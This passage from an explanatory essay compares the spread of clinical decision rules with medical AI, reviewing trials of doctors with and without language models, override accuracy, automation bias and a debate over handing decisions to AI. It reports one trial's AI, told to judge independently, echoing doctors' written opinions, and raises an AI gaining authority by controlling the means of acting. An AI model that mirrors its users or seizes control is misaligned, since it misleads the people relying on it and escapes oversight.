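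Medical regulators have little in place for AI systems that work autonomously. In June, a representative of the national federation of state medical boards explained that the federation's guidance treats AI as a tool to assist clinicians and does not cover autonomous use, according to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026). In August, the FDA published a discussion paper that considered assessing generative AI somewhat as examiners assess physicians. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, favours a licensing system, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The same article cites Michelle Mello's warning about "scope creep": once a health system has accepted a tool, the vendor may be able to change it substantially with less scrutiny than it first received.

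Legislators in Iowa, Idaho and other states have introduced bills to license AI medical services, many based on a template from the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favours AI. In November, the AMA adopted the position that AI can't be licensed as a physician. The dispute matters in practice because Utah's pilots depend on the state's temporary promise not to enforce the law, and the state can withdraw that promise at any time. A licence would give an AI system a more durable right to prescribe, and a regulator would have to decide what evidence to require for it.

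## Where the comparison between rules and AI holds and where it fails

Predicting the future of medical AI from the history of decision rules is an argument by analogy:

1. Rules gained authority over clinicians when certain conditions held.
2. AI systems resemble rules in the ways that mattered.
3. AI systems will therefore gain authority when the same conditions hold.

Rules gained authority over doctors under mostly practical conditions. Doctors followed a rule when it saved them trouble, as the neck rule did, or when someone else controlled the payment, the organ or the electric current. Accuracy helped but was neither necessary nor sufficient. This first premise rests on about a dozen tools, and a different dozen might suggest somewhat different conditions.

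The second premise has some direct support. *Bridging the Gap* (Peek, Capurro and colleagues, 2024) compares software that applies rules written by experts with software that learns from data. It describes a review of 111 studies, which found that mostly the same factors influence whether clinicians adopt either kind. The exceptions were intellectual property, regulation and social attitudes. Peek and colleagues add trust to these exceptions, because clinicians have little reason to doubt software that applies a well-established guideline.

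This evidence is largely opinion. Health professionals supplied 70% of the findings in that review, and in nine of 17 newer studies participants answered questions about AI in general rather than a particular system. The premise therefore needs testing against the specific ways AI differs from a rule.

### Updating and checking

Stiell's group finalized the ankle rules in 1993, so trials from the 1990s still apply to the rules doctors use today. A company may replace an AI model before researchers have published a trial of it. Easy updating should help AI spread in everyday practice. The National Academy of Medicine's *Meeting the Moment* lists laborious updating among the reasons the diagnostic programs of the 1970s and 1980s faded. But updating should also make AI slower to gain formal authority, because a guideline panel or regulator can't assume that evidence about one version applies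 to the next.

Versions of AI differ greatly. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested 20 large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) and four clinical tools on cases based on questions that generalist doctors had sent to specialists. The share of cases in which the advice could have caused severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. One company asked the researchers to repeat a test because it had been updating its product at the time.

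A rule is also easy to check. A second doctor can press the same points on an ankle, but nobody can retrace by hand how a language model reached its answer. That should make doctors more reluctant to defer to a model than to a rule. Some systems cite sources for this reason. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested how doctors respond to such systems. Forty-six dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could change their own.

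The sources made doctors more willing to defer to the AI, whether or not it was right. When a doctor was right and the AI was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. The numbers are small, and the doctors themselves judged which sources were supportive. Still, citations seem to remove much of the reluctance doctors should feel about a system they can't check, without giving them a reliable way to check it.

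### Many decisions, and findings the software collects

The ankle rules help with one decision, while a doctor can use the same language model for one problem after another. Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026) found in *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* that their system was about as accurate on rare diseases as on common ones, whereas physicians did worse as diseases became rarer. This breadth should speed up doctors' informal use of language models.

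It also makes proof harder to get. Stiell's group only had to count fractures and X-rays. Wu and colleagues had 29 physicians make 12,747 ratings of 4,249 possible actions to grade advice on just 100 basic cases in ten specialties. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which a doctor can't find by reading the advice. Formal authority is therefore likely to come one task at a time, as it has for reading eye photographs and renewing prescriptions.

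Most rules also depend on a clinician to collect the findings. Doctors using early diagnostic programs had to retype long lists of information, which the National Academy of Medicine gives as another reason the programs faded. Software that reads the record or questions the patient saves this work, which should speed the transfer of authority. It also removes some of the doctor's influence, because a doctor can change a Wells score by changing one opinion but can't affect the result this way if the software collects everything.

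AI systems have had mixed results so far. Peek and colleagues describe a Canadian emergency department where patients answered an AI system's questions on a tablet. The system couldn't exchange data with the hospital's other software, so staff had to print its reports and hand them to the doctors. Some reports contained errors that led doctors towards a wrong diagnosis. Only about 30% of doctors adopted the system, and improving it did not raise that share. It failed in much the same way as the Leeds program for abdominal pain.

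*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a more advanced arrangement, in which software made spoken suggestions while physicians were still questioning a simulated patient. The study found signs that physicians relied too much on the software.

### Vendors and patients

Commercial ownership seems to have slowed the spread of APACHE III but not of Epic's sepsis alert, probably because clinicians already used Epic's software, while hospitals had to buy APACHE III separately.

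Vendors also have money to promote a tool and a reason to seek payment for it. Insurers can resist. According to the National Academy of Medicine, they often want evidence that a tool improves health, which a company may not have needed to bring it to market. Overall, vendors will probably speed the transfer of authority, but the tools that spread fastest may be the best connected rather than the most accurate.

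Direct use by patients could be the most important difference. Apart from the public defibrillator, every rule in this history reached patients through a clinician, who could ignore it. In a pilot that Peek and colleagues describe, a phone app had more authority over patients than over doctors. Patients worried about a spot on their skin photographed it with the app before seeing their general practitioner. Among those with a harmless spot that the app rated low-risk, 54% said the rating would reassure them and they would cancel the visit. The general practitioners never changed their working diagnosis because of the app, though they sometimes changed the treatment.

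Only 50 patients took part, and patients who say they would cancel may not actually do so. Patients may also describe their symptoms to fit what they already believe. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, simulated patients with such biases markedly reduced the diagnostic accuracy of all six models tested. Ordinary conversation without the biases changed accuracy by at most six percentage points. The study did not include doctors, so it can't show whether they would have done better with the same patients.

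Because of these differences, informal use of AI is likely to spread faster than rules did. Formal authority may not spread faster, since AI systems are updated and cover many tasks, which makes it harder to say exactly what a regulator has approved.

### Doctors with and without language models

None of this settles whether doctors should keep the final say. To find out, researchers have to test the AI alone as well as doctors with and without it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found 67 diagnostic studies that compared people with and without AI, but only 36 also reported how the AI did alone.

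Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known trial, reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that doctors and AI together did not do best. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, then tried to improve the collaboration. Their system made its own assessment, compared it with the doctor's and listed where the two differed.

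| Trial | Doctors | Without AI | With AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 | 50 | 74% | 76% | 16 points above doctors without AI |
| Everett and colleagues, customised GPT-4 | 70 | 75% | 82% or 85% | 87% or 90% |
| Chanda and colleagues, Llama 4 with sources | 46 | 71% | 83% | 87% |

The first two trials graded written reasoning and the third used multiple-choice questions, so scores are not comparable across rows. Everett and colleagues report the two figures for the AI alone in different parts of their paper, and neither differs significantly from the scores of doctors using it. The last figure for Chanda's study comes from adding up its counts of right and wrong answers.

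Doctors in Everett's trial scored 85% if they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% if they gave their own first, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers had told the AI to analyse each case independently, but they noticed that when doctors went first, its analysis seemed to follow what they had written, which would make it a poor check on their opinion. The ankle rules can have this fault only if the doctor's expectations affect the examination.

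Wu and colleagues ran a trial with a newer model, GPT-5.4, in April 2026. Each of 101 American generalists wrote plans for six cases, two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. Doctors wrote better plans when they had access to AI, but they still scored below the leading models working alone. When they used GPT-5.4, they sent it an average of 1.8 messages per case and often left out its good recommendations.

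If the doctors had added all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the doctors' or the model's alone. The doctors evidently knew things that the model's plans left out. However, the scoring penalised incomplete plans, and a doctor may leave out routine advice because it seems too obvious to write down.

The same pattern appears outside medicine. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and pool 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.35. Only 171 comparisons could test the second finding, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work. Their 2024 analysis, mostly of older kinds of AI, had similar results.

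That earlier analysis also helps to explain the loss. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that combining a person with AI produced a gain of 0.46 when the person was better than the AI and a loss of 0.54 when the AI was better. In the 2026 analysis, teams also did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although this may reflect other differences between the studies.

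### When overrides help

Grove and Meehl wanted research on when to let clinicians override a formula. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) provide some in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* They collected seven datasets in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision.

The counts show how often overrides were right. The last column covers cases in which only the clinician or only the AI was right at first, and the clinician did not accept the AI's answer.

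| Task | Clinician right at first | AI right | Final decision right | Overrides that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeding risk on endoscopy | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 of 1,059 (39%) |
| Heart tracings | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 of 173 (41%) |
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 of 440 (46%) |
| Inflammation of the small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 of 686 (49%) |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 of 839 (59%) |
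| Growths in the bowel | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 of 1,205 (79%) |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 of 54 (83%) |

In the four tasks where the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, most overrides were wrong, and the clinicians would have done better by accepting every AI answer. In the other three, most overrides were right, and the final decisions were better than those of either the clinicians or the AI alone. The largest gain, nine percentage points, was on spinal X-rays. The clinicians and the AI were about equally accurate on these, but they made different mistakes, and the clinicians could often tell which answer to trust.

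Chanda's study fits the pattern. The AI was more accurate than the doctors, who overrode it correctly 31 times and wrongly 61 times. Overrides were right 41% of the time when no source seemed to support the AI's answer and 22% of the time when one did. Doctors' overrides were more often right when they had better grounds, as Grove and Meehl had hoped, but most were still wrong.

These results are evidence against letting doctors freely override an AI that is clearly better at a task. They are weaker evidence about exceptions like Meehl's broken leg. The clinicians mostly judged images, recordings or written questions, and had no patient who might mention a fact that the AI lacked. Five of the seven AI systems were simulated. A doctor who has relevant information that the software lacks has a better reason to override it than one who reads the same image differently.

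### Accepting wrong advice

Doctors also make the opposite mistake, accepting wrong advice that they would have rejected or never considered on their own. Researchers call this automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan of 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. All could consult diagnoses from GPT-4o, but for half of the physicians the researchers had planted errors in the diagnoses for three of the six cases. Those physicians scored 73%, compared with 85% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points.

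Experience offers some protection against wrong advice from an AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

Both studies planted far more errors than a good system should make, so they measure how badly a wrong answer misleads doctors but not how often that happens in practice. They still weaken the assumption that a doctor who signs off on each decision will catch the AI's mistakes. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that people defer more to AI when its answers are harder to verify, and that the AI's explanations don't reliably prevent this.

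Doctors often can't tell good AI advice from bad, so they reject some good advice and accept some bad. Urging them to trust AI more would lead them to accept more of both. A hospital could do more by directing doctors' attention to the kinds of cases in which they have outperformed the software.

### Losing the skill to check

Doctors may also become less able to catch errors as they use AI. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced AI to help find growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before and 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after.

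The doctors were experienced, so a lack of training is unlikely to explain the fall. But one before-and-after comparison without control centres can't establish that AI causes doctors to lose skill.

The neck rule, by contrast, continued to affect practice after its order form was no longer used. Doctors can memorise a few criteria, but not how software recognises a growth in a video. If the Polish finding holds up, AI could be harder to give up than a rule, because doctors would be worse at the task without it and would have less basis for overriding it.

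### Handing over decisions outside medicine

In November 2026 a similar dispute broke out over decisions far beyond medicine. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some employees at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, believe people will, and in many cases should, hand authority to AI systems much more intelligent than any human. Supporters use an argument like Meehl's. Once statistics show that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, they say, people should drive far less, if at all.

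Mills quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as wanting to turn over "life-critical, safety-critical cases" to AI. Amodei has also said people will want to stay in charge of many decisions even if the decisions are worse as a result. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said people should have agency over the future.

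*Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will. He distinguished between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". Axios stood by its report.

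The medical history supports the distinction between governing and completing a task. Driving resembles public defibrillation because the task is limited and researchers can count deaths and injuries. An AI-designed drug can go through the same trials as any other. In both cases, people outside the AI system can measure its results and withdraw it.

Governing a society has no such limits and no agreed outcome. Mills cites a 2024 essay in which Amodei described a possible economy where AI systems distribute resources based on what they think makes sense to reward in people. Before Americans could use MELD to distribute even one resource, they had to decide that livers should go to the sickest patients. Britain chose a different goal. Data on deaths can show how well a score serves either goal, but not which goal is right.

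The studies of overrides could also count how often clinicians were right to disagree only because each case had a correct answer, such as whether a bone was broken. A decision about taxes or war has no comparable answer, and a country can't randomly assign half its people to a different government. Mistakes in such decisions would also be harder to detect and correct than the MELD score's disadvantage for women was.

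These missing conditions weaken the case for a handover but might not prevent one, just as weak evidence did not prevent Ontario's backboard protocol. Outside medicine, too, an AI system could gain authority because it controls the means of acting and people no longer accept anyone else as the judge, even if its decisions are no better.
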